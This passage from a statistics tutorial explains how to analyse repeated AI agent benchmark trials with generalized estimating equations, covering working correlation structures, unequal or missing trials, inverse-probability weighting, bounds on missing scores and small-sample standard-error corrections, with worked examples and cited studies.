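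Order can still matter if leftover files or a changing website affect later trials. An evaluator who suspects this should look at the scores by date or trial number before choosing an autoregressive structure.

### When independence and exchangeable agree exactly

Suppose $G$ agents each make $K$ trials on each of $n$ questions. We model each agent with its own log-odds instead of using an intercept and differences, which only relabels the coefficients. Let $X$ be the matrix, the same for every question, with one row per trial and one column per agent, containing 1 where that agent made that trial and 0 elsewhere.

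Multiply the exchangeable matrix $R$ by one agent's column of $X$. Every trial by that agent gets $1+(K-1)\alpha$, and every trial by another agent gets $K\alpha$. The result is constant within each agent, so it is a combination of the columns of $X$. We can therefore write

$$RX=XM,\qquad M=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha K\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1'$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1'$ is a $G\times G$ grid of ones. It follows that $R^{-1}X=XM^{-1}$, provided that $\alpha$ is a value for which $R$ has an inverse.

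Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of the agents' variances, $\mu_a(1-\mu_a)$. In a logistic regression $D=X\Lambda$, and the contribution of question $i$ to the estimating equation becomes

$$U_i=D'V^{-1}(Y_i-\mu)=C\,X'(Y_i-\mu),\qquad C=\Lambda^{1/2}M^{-1}\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

The list $X'(Y_i-\mu)$ contains the sum of each agent's residuals on question $i$, and is that question's contribution to the estimating equations under independence. The exchangeable structure multiplies it by $C$, which is invertible and the same for every question. The contributions therefore sum to zero at the same $\mu$ under both structures, and each agent's fitted success rate is the share of its trials that passed.

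The standard errors agree because $C$ cancels. The steepness matrix is $B=nK\,C\Lambda$, so

$$B^{-1}U_i=\frac{1}{nK}\Lambda^{-1}X'(Y_i-\mu)$$

The sandwich variance is the sum, over questions, of this column times its transpose. It does not contain $\alpha$, so the uncorrected sandwich standard errors are the same for every value of $\alpha$.

The proof uses the exchangeable structure only in the step $RX=XM$. The block structure also satisfies this equation, because all trials by one agent have the same total correlation with any given agent's trials. The AR(1) structure does not satisfy it, because trials at the end of the sequence have fewer close neighbours than trials in the middle.

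### What breaks the equality

Unequal numbers of trials break it, because an exchangeable structure then weights questions differently from independence.

A question-level column, such as whether the question has a figure, can also make the estimates depend on the working correlation, though not for a single agent with equal trials. With several agents, the fitted variances depend on both the agent and the question, so $C$ differs between questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two agents each make one trial on every question. Agent A passes 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, while agent B passes 80% and 20%. The odds ratio for B against A is 0.44 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. A regression with a difficulty column but no interaction estimates a single odds ratio, which in large samples is 0.307 under independence and 0.304 under an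 exchangeable correlation of 0.5.

The two estimates differ slightly because the equation assumes one odds ratio for both kinds of question, but the ratios differ. If the ratio were the same for both, the two estimates would converge to it. Adding the interaction between agent and difficulty makes the estimates exactly equal again, because $C$ is then constant within each kind of question.

The equality also fails when the model includes columns that vary within an agent's own trials, such as the wording of the prompt, unless every wording occurs equally often on every question and has its own coefficient for each agent.

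### Model-based and sandwich errors

Even when the sandwich errors are identical, the model-based errors can differ widely because they rely on the assumed correlations. These are the standard errors of the log-odds difference between agents A and B in the invented benchmark, calculated without small-sample adjustments:

| Structure | Model-based | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.586 | 0.313 |
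| Exchangeable, $\alpha=0.47$ | 0.427 | 0.313 |
| Block, $\rho_w=0.43$, $\rho_b=0.50$ | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The model-based error under the exchangeable structure is 36% too large. The variance of a difference depends on $1+(K-1)\rho_w-K\rho_b$, which is 0.29 with the two separate estimates. The exchangeable structure replaces both with 0.47, which raises the value to 0.53. The block structure gives the correct error here because it reproduces both correlations.

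In other data the exchangeable model-based standard error can be too small. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) analyses an experiment on the size of brain cells in mice, with the cells clustered by mouse. For one interaction between two treatments, the exchangeable fit gives a model-based standard error of 2.7 and a sandwich standard error of 5.1. The estimate is 3.3 model-based standard errors from zero, but 1.7 sandwich standard errors from zero.

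The same textbook fits a logistic GEE to a public-health intervention, again with both structures. These are the results for one of the treatment arms, a promotion programme with a subsidy:

| Structure | Coefficient | Model-based error | Sandwich error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.756 | 0.055 | 0.203 |
| Exchangeable | 0.779 | 0.150 | 0.179 |

The exchangeable structure brings the model-based error much closer to the sandwich error, but the model-based error remains too small. The structure also reduces the sandwich error by 12%. This advantage disappears for this arm when a strongly predictive covariate is added, with sandwich errors of 0.119 under independence and 0.127 under the exchangeable structure.

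An evaluator should therefore check which standard error the software has printed before asking whether the structure was right.

### How much precision a better structure gains

A working correlation can improve precision when a predictor varies within questions in an uneven pattern. Suppose an evaluator runs one agent twice on each of 100 questions and picks one of two prompts at random for each trial. About half the questions will get both prompts, and the rest will get the same prompt twice. With a within-question correlation of 0.6, a success rate near 0.60 and a small difference between the prompts, the standard errors of that difference are:

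| Design | Independence | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompt on each trial | 0.069 | 0.055 |
| Each prompt once per question | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The exchangeable structure reduces the error by 20% in the random design because it puts more weight on questions that got both prompts, where question difficulty cancels out of the comparison. An evaluator who can still change the design can reduce the error further, at no extra cost, by giving every question both prompts. The choice of structure then makes no difference.

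Liang and Zeger calculated how much precision different structures lose in large samples. Their clusters have ten observations each, with a predictor that tends to rise over time. The following figures are efficiencies, meaning the variance under the correct structure divided by the variance under the one used, when the true structure is exchangeable:

| Working structure | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.7 |
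|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Exchangeable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoregressive | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Neighbouring trials only | 0.95 | 0.23 |

A wrong guess about the correlation can be much worse than ignoring it. When clusters had one to eight observations instead of ten, the efficiency of the independence working correlation fell to 0.82. If the true structure is autoregressive with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, the independence and exchangeable working correlations both have an efficiency of 0.88.

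*GEE analysis of clustered binary data with diverging number of covariates* reports simulations in which independence did worse than the correct exchangeable structure. Each cluster had three pass-or-fail outcomes with a true exchangeable correlation of 0.5, and the predictors varied within clusters. With 500 clusters and 19 coefficients, the mean squared error was 42% lower with the exchangeable structure than with independence, and 32% lower with an autoregressive structure, even though that structure was wrong. With 3,000 clusters and 36 coefficients, the gain from the exchangeable structure was only 10%. The number of coefficients increased along with the number of clusters, so the results do not isolate the effect of having more clusters.

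Benchmarks are usually closer to Liang and Zeger's equal clusters than to these simulations, because evaluators choose which agents attempt which questions. The simulations are more relevant to a regression with many covariates that differ from trial to trial.

### Limits on correlations between pass-or-fail scores

Two pass-or-fail scores with different success rates cannot be perfectly correlated. Suppose one agent passes 10% of trials and another passes 90%. Both can pass together at most 10% of the time, so their covariance is at most $0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.01$. Each score has a variance of 0.09, so the correlation is at most $0.01/0.09=0.11$. In general, for success rates $p_1\le p_2$,

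$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

Rates of 0.3 and 0.7 allow a correlation of up to 0.43, and equal rates allow up to 1.

The limit matters for real agents. Mustahsan and colleagues report that GPT-4o passed 6.6% of trials on GAIA level 3 and GPT-5 passed 44.2%. With these pass rates, a GPT-4o trial and a GPT-5 trial can have a correlation of at most 0.30, while two GPT-5 trials on the same question had a correlation of about 0.63. An exchangeable structure uses the same correlation for both kinds of pair, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

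The fitted $\alpha$ can therefore describe a correlation pattern that no set of pass-or-fail scores could have. *GEE analysis of clustered binary data with diverging number of covariates* follows Chaganty and Joe in treating the working correlation as a set of weights. If it is only a set of weights, an impossible correlation is not an error in itself, and the sandwich variance remains valid in large samples. But the analyst should not quote $\alpha$ as a measure of agents' consistency, and the impossible correlation is another reason not to trust the model-based standard error.

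### Covariates that respond to the trial

Structures other than independence rely on the condition that Pepe and Anderson identified in 1994, and a column such as the number of tool calls can violate it. They focused on measurements over time but extended the result to correlated data in general, which includes repeated trials.

Qian, Walton, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, work through a case with two observations per cluster. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the predictor on two trials, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the residuals and $w_{kl}$ for the entries of $V^{-1}$. For a linear regression, the cluster's contribution to the equation for the predictor's coefficient is

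$$w_{11}x_1r_1+w_{22}x_2r_2+w_{12}(x_2r_1+x_1r_2)$$

If the equation for the mean is right, $x_1r_1$ and $x_2r_2$ both average zero. Nothing in that equation makes $x_2r_1$ average zero, because it pairs the residual of one trial with the predictor of another. There are two ways to remove the problem. Under independence $w_{12}$ is zero, so the cross terms vanish. Otherwise the analyst needs

$$E[Y_k\mid x_k]=E[Y_k\mid x_1,x_2]$$

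for both trials, so that the predictor on the other trial adds no information about this one. The condition holds automatically for a predictor that is constant within the question.

The number of tool calls in a trial will usually violate this condition. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. An agent passes 90% of trials on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, however many calls it makes. It makes many calls in 20% of trials on easy questions and 80% of trials on hard ones. Averaged over questions, it passes 78% of trials with few calls and 42% of trials with many, a gap of 36 percentage points.

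A linear regression with an independence structure recovers the 36 points in large samples. With an exchangeable structure and equal working variances, the same regression gives 31 points if there are two trials per question and 9 if there are ten. The estimate changes with the number of trials, even for the same agent and questions, because the exchangeable structure gives more weight to comparisons between trials on the same question, where the true gap is zero.

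In the example, making more calls has zero effect on success, and none of these numbers measures that effect. The 36 points only describe the difference in success rate between trials with few calls and trials with many. A marginal model defines this difference, and an independence structure estimates it without the extra condition.

Qian and colleagues considered HeartSteps, a phone app that could suggest physical activity five times a day for 42 days. They wanted to adjust for recent step counts, which earlier suggestions may have changed. A benchmark has the same problem if an agent keeps a memory between trials and the regression includes the previous trial's result. Qian and colleagues also point out that a mixed model with a random intercept can have the same bias, because it corresponds to a GEE with an exchangeable structure.

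### Two exchangeable fits that failed

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested agents in a simulated six-step supply chain, where one agent handled each step and could report a suspected defect. Arslan predicted that agents would report less when told they shared responsibility than when each was made individually responsible, and that this gap would widen as the steps were divided among more companies. The study compared this pattern with one from similar wording about documentation.

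The analysis plan, which Arslan registered before collecting the data, specified a GEE with an exchangeable structure, clustered by base case. Each of the 480 cases appeared in 12 experimental conditions, with and without a defect, five times each. That makes up to 120 runs of the chain per cluster. The exchangeable fit did not converge for either of the two models that played the agents, so Arslan reported an independence fit and declared the change. An appendix gives the main contrast, in percentage points with 95% intervals, under four specifications:

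| Specification | GPT-4.1 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GEE, exchangeable (registered) | 0.22 (−3.90 to 4.34), not converged | Not converged |
| GEE, independence (reported) | 1.08 (−3.05 to 5.22) | −1.29 (−4.11 to 1.52) |
| Mixed model, variational fit | 1.66 (−5.33 to 8.66) | −3.83 (−8.55 to 0.89) |
| Mixed model, most probable values | 0.20 (−30.98 to 31.37) | −5.69 (−26.65 to 15.27) |

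Every interval in the table includes zero, and Arslan concludes that the null result does not come from the fallback. The alternatives support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The first row for GPT-4.1 Mini records where the software stopped, so it is not a solution of the estimating equation. The last row is so imprecise that it is consistent with almost any result, and Arslan describes the variational intervals as approximate.

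The design gives a better reason to trust the independence fit. Every case appears equally often in every condition, as in the proof above, with conditions in place of agents. If the regression has a coefficient for every condition and no runs are missing, a converged exchangeable fit must give the same estimates as the independence fit. Arslan dropped runs with invalid output, so the design may not have been perfectly balanced. The difference between 0.22 and 1.08 probably comes from those missing runs, the exchangeable fit's failure to converge, or both.

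Arslan attributes the failure to large differences between cases, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.1 to 7.8 on the log-odds scale. If an average case has a 50% reporting rate and the standard deviation is 4.1, a case one standard deviation above average has a rate of about 98%, and a case one standard deviation below has a rate of about 2%. Such differences imply a high correlation, but an exchangeable matrix with $\alpha=0.9$ is valid, so they may not fully explain the failure.

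Large clusters can make the fit unstable. If a fitted success rate is 0.001, one pass has a Pearson residual of about 32, and a few of these can dominate the estimate of $\alpha$. An exchangeable matrix for 120 trials is valid only when $\alpha$ is between −0.008 and 1, so an estimate just below zero can be out of range. With 288 responses per cluster and $\alpha=0.5$, the equation weights comparisons within a question 289 times as heavily as the question's average. A small change in $\alpha$ or in a fitted variance can then change the coefficients substantially, which in turn changes the next estimate of $\alpha$.

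Leelar and colleagues had clusters of that size in their study of prompts for database code. They fitted a GEE to 87,552 pass-or-fail outcomes in 304 question clusters. Each question appeared under six model configurations, three phrasings, two programming languages and eight prompt conditions. The regression included these four factors, the database, the difficulty, scores for ambiguity and complexity, and interactions. The exchangeable fit was numerically unstable and did not converge, so they discarded it and reported the independence fit with sandwich standard errors clustered by question.

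The failure had little effect on their main conclusions, because their primary analysis compared conditions question by question and used the GEE only as a check. Independence was arguably the better choice for that check anyway. The ambiguity score varies between phrasings of the same question, and an ambiguous novice phrasing may mean that the question is hard under the expert phrasing too. If so, the Pepe and Anderson condition fails, and an exchangeable fit could have converged to biased coefficients without warning.

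### Choosing a structure in advance

Software often offers a criterion for choosing between structures after fitting them. The best known is QIC, which the statistician Wei Pan proposed in 2001. For a structure $R$ it is

$$\mathrm{QIC}(R)=-2Q(\hat\beta_R)+2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\hat B_{\text{ind}}\hat V_R\right)$$

$Q$ is the log-likelihood calculated as if all trials were independent, $\hat B_{\text{ind}}$ is the steepness matrix under independence, $\hat V_R$ is the sandwich variance under $R$, and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower values are better.

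In a balanced comparison of agents, QIC is no help in choosing between independence and exchangeable working correlations, because both give the same coefficients and sandwich variances. In the invented benchmark, the trace in QIC's penalty term is 4.57, the sum of the two agents' design effects, and QIC is 74.3 under either structure.

In unbalanced data, QIC can distinguish between working correlation structures. The independence fit maximises $Q$ by definition, so another structure can have a lower QIC only if its variance term is smaller. This comparison is useful if both structures estimate the same coefficients, but if a predictor such as tool calls violates the Pepe and Anderson condition, QIC may favour a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If an analyst tries several structures and keeps the one with the lowest QIC or the smallest p-value, the reported standard error also doesn't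 account for that selection.

Fixing the working correlation structure before seeing the scores is safer. For a balanced comparison of agents, independence with sandwich standard errors is the natural choice because it loses no efficiency and has no $\alpha$ to estimate. It can still fail if an agent passes or fails every trial, so the analysis plan should cover that case. *Linear Model and Extensions* also recommends independence as sufficient for many applications, despite some loss of efficiency.

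An exchangeable structure is worth considering when the benchmark has many questions and the evaluator has assigned predictors unevenly within them, as with the random prompts. The plan should then state the fallback, the number of iterations and tolerance that define a failed fit, and whether the report will include both sets of results. Arslan's plan named the exchangeable structure but no fallback, so the switch to independence had to be reported as a deviation.

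Not all statisticians favour working independence. Breitung, Chaganty and colleagues (2010), in *Discussion of "Generalized Estimating Equations"*, encourage careful modelling of the correlation to improve efficiency, but note theoretical problems that are most serious when data are missing. *Regression Models for Discrete Longitudinal Responses* advises against working independence for estimating changes over time when responses are missing, because a closer approximation to the true covariance substantially reduces the bias. This advice would apply to a benchmark evaluator who wants to know whether success changes from the first trial to the last but stops running a question after an early failure.

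## What if questions have unequal numbers of valid trials?

An evaluator who plans ten trials per question may end up with ten scores on some questions and two on others. The choice of working correlation can then affect both the estimated success rate and its precision. The evaluator also has to decide whether the average should give equal weight to each question or to each trial, and judge what the missing trials would probably have shown.

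### How the counts become unequal

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents optimise programs, scored three runs by each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks, 768 in all. Another 215 runs ended in API failures, where the connection to a hosted model broke down, and 108 in infrastructure cancellations. Continuations and new runs replaced all the missing scores. Without them, some agents would have had fewer than three scores on some tasks.

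Some evaluators make the counts unequal on purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an adaptive method that keeps sampling questions with uncertain estimates and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 questions and ten planned trials each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, depending on the settings.

### Wrong, rerun or missing

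A failure by the agent should normally count as a 0. A failure of the test system shows nothing about the agent, so the evaluator should rerun the trial or leave its score missing. In practice this means:

| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent gives a wrong or unusable answer | Score it as wrong |
| The agent uses up its time, tokens or memory | Grade what it left behind, which is usually wrong |
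| The agent breaks its own environment | Grade the result |
| The environment fails to start, or an API goes down | Rerun the trial |
| The grader returns no readable verdict | Grade the saved output again |
| Nobody can rerun or regrade the trial | Leave it missing and report it |

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, makes a similar distinction. Its *Scoring Policy* counts an unreadable answer from the agent as incorrect, but leaves the trial unscored if a model grader's verdict is unreadable. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of infrastructure repair, retries trials that fail before the agent starts work. After that, it grades any damage the agent does, so an agent can't get another attempt by disabling a network interface.

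Failed calls can look the same but have either cause. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of GPT-6 Luna's failed in the first round. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero and a broken rule. Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures disappeared once the software stayed within that limit. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round, each because it spent all 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. Luna's failed calls should be rerun, but DeepSeek's count as failures under the stated token budget.

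Timeouts are often the largest category. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed trials on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench. They graded the timed-out trials anyway, and 11.8% passed. Extending the time limit closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4. If timeouts count as failures, as they do in the GAIA study, the success rate measures success within the time limit, and a slow server can lower the rate. Inspect's *Setting Limits* describes a "working limit" that excludes time spent waiting for rate limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead gives every task eight hours, which frontier models rarely use up.

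Rerunning crashed trials can introduce bias if crashes are more common when the agent is failing. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its trials, finishes and fails 30%, and gets stuck in a loop that crashes the software in the other 20%. Rerunning every crash until the trial finishes raises the success rate from 0.5 to $0.5/0.8=0.625$. Dropping the crashes gives the same figure, so a complete set of scores doesn't rule out bias from the crashed trials. Inspect's *Handling Errors* warns that repeated retries can give some inputs a higher chance of success, and recommends comparing retried samples with the rest.

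The evaluator should therefore fix these rules before seeing any scores. *ETA* (2026), a study of agents for embodied tasks, requires this. *Accelerate Bench* chose which three runs to count by completion time and run status, not by score.

### Two averages and informative cluster size

Let $m_i$ be the number of valid trials on question $i$, and $\hat p_i$ the share of them that passed. The usual benchmark score is the question average, the mean of the $\hat p_i$. The trial average instead gives every valid trial the same weight:

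$$\hat p_{\text{trial}}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\hat p_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The trial average minus the question average equals the covariance across questions between the number of valid trials $m_i$ and the pass rate $\hat p_i$, divided by the mean number of valid trials. The two averages are equal if $m_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are uncorrelated.

Biostatisticians call such a relation informative cluster size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give the example of pregnant animals exposed to a toxin. The most susceptible mothers may lose more fetuses and also have more pups with birth defects, so small litters have high defect rates. For one agent, cluster size is informative if

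$$E[\hat p_i\mid m_i]\neq E[\hat p_i]$$

In a regression with predictors, the comparison is between trials with the same predictor values.

The choice of average can change a conclusion. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a published trial and got odds ratios from 1.38 ($p=0.17$) to 1.83 ($p=0.03$). The odds ratio depended on whether the analysis gave equal weight to each patient or to each cluster, and on whether it compared the treatments overall or within clusters.

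Either weighting can make sense in medicine, because a large hospital treats more patients. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for cluster trials, includes the weighting in the definition of the effect of interest. In a benchmark, the number of valid trials usually depends on the evaluator's budget and on server errors, so the question average is the natural target. The trial average would suit a benchmark whose trial counts matched how often users make each request.

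### The weights inside the regression

A GEE with only an intercept has one fitted success rate, $\mu$, for all trials. Every score then has the same variance, which cancels from the estimating equation. The contribution of question $i$ becomes

$$U_i=\mathbf 1'R_i^{-1}(Y_i-\mu\mathbf 1)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $m_i$ ones. Each row of an exchangeable matrix adds up to $1+(m_i-1)\rho$. Multiplying $\mathbf 1$ by $R_i$ therefore multiplies it by that number, and the inverse divides by it:

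$$U_i=\frac{m_i}{1+(m_i-1)\rho}\,(\hat p_i-\mu)$$

The contributions sum to zero when $\mu$ is a weighted average of the $\hat p_i$, with weights

$$w_i=\frac{m_i}{1+(m_i-1)\rho}$$

Under independence, $\rho$ is zero and each question's weight is $m_i$, so the estimate is the average over all trials. Under an exchangeable structure, the weight is the number of independent trials equivalent to the question's $m_i$ correlated trials. This weight approaches 1 for every question as $\rho$ approaches 1.

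Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions with ten valid trials each and a success rate of 0.9, and 50 hard questions with two valid trials each and a success rate of 0.3. These are the expected results:

| Analysis | Weight, easy question | Weight, hard question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Exchangeable, $\rho$ fixed at 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 0.65 |
| Equal weight per question | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

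The exchangeable result equals neither of the two averages. It would also change if the software estimated $\rho$. Averaging the residual products over all pairs of trials, about 98% of which come from easy questions, gives a $\rho$ of about 0.18 and a success rate of 0.71. Seaman and colleagues advise using only an independence structure when cluster size is informative. When it isn't, an exchangeable structure can give a more precise estimate, as *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) points out.

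### Giving every question the same weight

Keeping the independence structure and multiplying each trial's residual by $1/m_i$ fixes this. Each question then has a total weight of $m_i\times1/m_i=1$, and the regression returns the question average of 0.60. The standard error still comes from the sandwich formula, with trials clustered by question. *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials* uses these weights with a small-sample correction, but cites no research on whether the standard errors are unbiased.

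With an exchangeable structure, the weights recover neither average. *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (2025) reports this for mixed models, and the same happens with a GEE in the example. Multiplying each question's contribution by $1/m_i$ leaves it with a weight of $1/[1+(m_i-1)\rho]$, so with $\rho=0.5$ a hard question counts 3.7 times as much as an easy one. The estimate is 0.43, lower than either average.

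If cluster size is not informative, weighting questions equally can reduce precision. Seaman and colleagues consider clusters that have one or four members with equal probability. If the members are independent, the trial average has 64% of the variance of the question average. With a within-question correlation of 0.6, typical of the GAIA results, the variance of the question average is about 13% lower than that of the trial average.

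A test for informative cluster size checks whether the weighted and unweighted estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Seaman and colleagues prefer to run both analyses and see whether the result changes substantially. Their approach is also better for benchmarks, because a test on a few dozen questions could easily miss a real difference.

Comparisons between agents need more care, since one agent may lose more trials than another. *Model-robust and efficient covariate adjustment for cluster-randomized experiments* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) discusses the equivalent problem of a treatment that affects how many patients enter the data. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two agents each have success rates of 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones. Agent A has ten valid trials on every question, while agent B has ten on each easy question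 and two on each hard one. The trial averages are 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, although the agents are equally good.

Weighting by the total number of trials on each question, 20 or 12, makes the gap slightly larger, with averages of 0.53 and 0.75. The correct weight is $1/m_{ia}$, where $m_{ia}$ is the number of valid trials of agent $a$ on question $i$. This gives both agents an average of 0.60. Huang and Leroux proposed weights of this kind in 2011. Seaman and colleagues note that every cluster must contain at least one observation of each type, which here means at least one valid trial by each agent on every question.

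Evaluation software may use one of these averages by default without showing which. By default, Inspect averages each question's valid trials first, which gives the question average. If one of a question's two trials passes and the other has no readable verdict, the question scores 1.0 and the summary shows no unscored samples. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of agent skill libraries, averages the valid tasks within each repeat and then averages the three repeats. In the example with easy and hard questions, that method would give 0.80 if the lost trials were spread evenly across repeats.

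### When the missing trials would have failed

Weights of $1/m_i$ give every question the same total weight, but they don't remove bias in the pass rate among a question's valid trials. Suppose the evaluator had launched ten trials on every question and lost eight on each hard one. If those eight would all have failed, the true success rate on hard questions is $2\times0.3/10=0.06$ and the question average is 0.48. The weighted regression still gives 0.60, because it uses the pass rate from the two surviving trials for all ten.

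*Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) distinguishes the average over observed members from the average over complete clusters, which include the missing members. The $1/m_i$ weights recover the complete-cluster average if every question has at least one valid trial and, for any given number of losses, all sets of lost trials are equally likely. A rate limit that interrupts trials at random would satisfy the second condition, but a memory limit that mostly stops long, failing trials would not.

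Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Hossain, Diaz Ordaz and Bartlett (2016), in *Missing binary outcomes under covariate dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials*, define them as follows:

- *Missing completely at random*: the chance that a score is missing does not depend on any of the data, as an ordinary GEE assumes.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on data the analyst has, such as the question's difficulty or earlier scores.
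- *Missing not at random*: the chance still depends on the missing score after accounting for the available data, as when failing trials are more likely to crash.

The scores alone cannot show whether data are missing at random or not at random, so the analyst has to judge from why they are missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists latency, rate limits and safety refusals as sources of scores missing completely at random. That is doubtful for refusals, because they depend on the question's content. Refusals are also part of the model's behaviour, and Inspect scores them by default.

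### Inverse-probability weighting

If scores are missing at random, the analyst can weight each valid trial by the inverse of its probability of being observed, $\pi_{ik}$. With $r_{ik}=1$ for a valid trial and 0 for a missing one, the equation for a single average is

$$\sum_i\sum_k\frac{r_{ik}}{\pi_{ik}}\,(Y_{ik}-\mu)=0$$

A trial with a 20% chance of being observed has a weight of 5, so it represents itself and, on average, four similar missing trials. In the example, weighting trials of hard questions by 5 and trials of easy ones by 1 gives $(450+5\times30)/(500+500)=0.60$. The method needs accurate probabilities, and none of them can be zero.

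Adaptive stopping can violate that last condition. Suppose an evaluator makes up to three attempts at each question but stops after the first pass. Half the questions have a success rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.3, so the true average is 0.60. The expected question average is 0.70, because stopping on a pass inflates the pass rate within each question. The trial average is about 0.50, because hard questions get more trials. No weights can correct this, since a trial after a pass has no chance of being observed.

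A small change to the design makes weighting possible. After a question's first pass, the evaluator could run the remaining trials with probability 0.25 and give any that it runs a weight of 4. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, also describes using sampling probabilities to correct for uneven selection of questions. Unlike the example above, Pilditch's method stops once the estimate is precise enough and analyses the scores with a hierarchical Bayesian model.

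### Bounds on the missing scores

When nobody knows why trials are missing, the analyst can calculate the benchmark score twice, counting all the missing trials first as wrong and then as right. If the evaluator planned $K$ trials per question and $s_i$ of the valid ones passed, the bounds are

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{s_i}{K}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\frac{s_i+K-m_i}{K}$$

The distance between the two bounds is the share of planned trials that are missing. In the example with 40% missing, the bounds are 0.48 and 0.88. If the missing trials would have passed at half the rate of the valid ones on the same question, the average would be 0.54. The bounds account only for uncertainty about the missing scores, so a confidence interval has to extend below the lower bound and above the upper one to allow for sampling error.

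Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, specify both bounds for any run that remains unscorable after a rerun, and count a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure. Such bounds are most informative when few trials are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) narrows them for missing customer ratings by using language models to extract information from chat transcripts. Similarly, an evaluator could read the logs of crashed trials and count a trial as a failure if the agent had already made an irreversible mistake.

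Even small losses can matter in a close comparison. Suppose two agents each had 1,000 planned trials, spread equally over the questions. Agent A passed 620 and lost 20, while agent B passed 580 and lost 50. A's success rate is then between 62% and 64%, and B's is between 58% and 63%. The difference could be anything from 6 points in A's favour to 1 point in B's, before allowing for sampling error.

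## How many questions does the method need?

An evaluator who runs one agent 100 times on each of 15 questions has 1,500 rows, but the sandwich formula uses only 15 independent contributions, one per question. GEE theory assumes that there are many contributions, so that their sum is roughly normal and their squares can be used to estimate the variance of that sum.

### Why the standard error comes out too small

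The sandwich formula uses squared residuals around the fitted success rates because the true rates are unknown. Fitting pulls these rates towards the observed scores, so the residuals are smaller on average than the true errors. If one agent attempts each of $n$ questions the same number of times, the sum of squared deviations of the question averages from their own mean is, on average, $(n-1)/n$ of the sum around the population mean. Taking the square root makes the standard error about 6.5% too small with eight questions, 3.4% with 15 and 0.5% with 100.

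In a regression, the leverage matrix measures how strongly the scores on question $i$ pull on their own fitted rates:

$$H_i=D_iB^{-1}D_i'V_i^{-1}$$

The best-known corrections adjust for this pull. Mancl and DeRouen replace the residuals $r_i=Y_i-\mu_i$ with $(I-H_i)^{-1}r_i$, which tends to overcorrect. Kauermann and Carroll use $(I-H_i)^{-1/2}r_i$, which removes most of the bias if the working covariance is right. Fay and Graubard instead rescale the question's contribution $U_i$, dividing its entry for coefficient $j$ by $\sqrt{1-\min(0.75,\,q_{ij})}$. Here $q_{ij}$ is the $j$th diagonal entry of $D_i'V_i^{-1}D_iB^{-1}$, roughly the question's share of the information about that coefficient. The limit of 0.75 prevents a very large correction when a single question supplies nearly all the information.

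In a balanced comparison with only agent indicators, every question has the same $D_i$ and $V_i$ and supplies a share of $1/n$. The corrections then reduce to simple multipliers. These are the results for the difference between agents A and B in the invented benchmark of six questions:

| Correction | Multiplier | Standard error, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.076 |
| Kauermann–Carroll or Fay–Graubard | $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ | 0.083 |
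| Mancl–DeRouen | $n/(n-1)$ | 0.091 |

The middle row is what Miller's formula gives, so an evaluator with balanced data can get it without special software.

A corrected variance is about right on average, but with few questions it can be far off in any one benchmark. A multiplier from the t distribution allows for this. With $n-1$ degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57 for six questions, 2.36 for eight, 2.14 for 15 and 2.02 for 40. In a balanced comparison, the interval for a difference in success rates is then exactly the one from a paired t-test on the question averages. In other designs, a common choice for the degrees of freedom is the number of clusters minus the number of coefficients.

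### Simulations with few clusters

Most of the evidence on these corrections comes from medical trials that randomise whole clinics or villages. Thompson, Hemming and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of small-sample standard-error corrections for generalised estimating equations*, simulated stepped-wedge trials, in which clusters switch from control to treatment at different times. The outcome was pass-or-fail, with a starting rate of 30% in the control condition. The within-cluster correlation at any one time was between 0.01 and 0.1. They first compared five corrections in 64 scenarios with 18 clusters, then tested the best two in 690 scenarios with 6 to 54 clusters, using 1,000 data sets per scenario.

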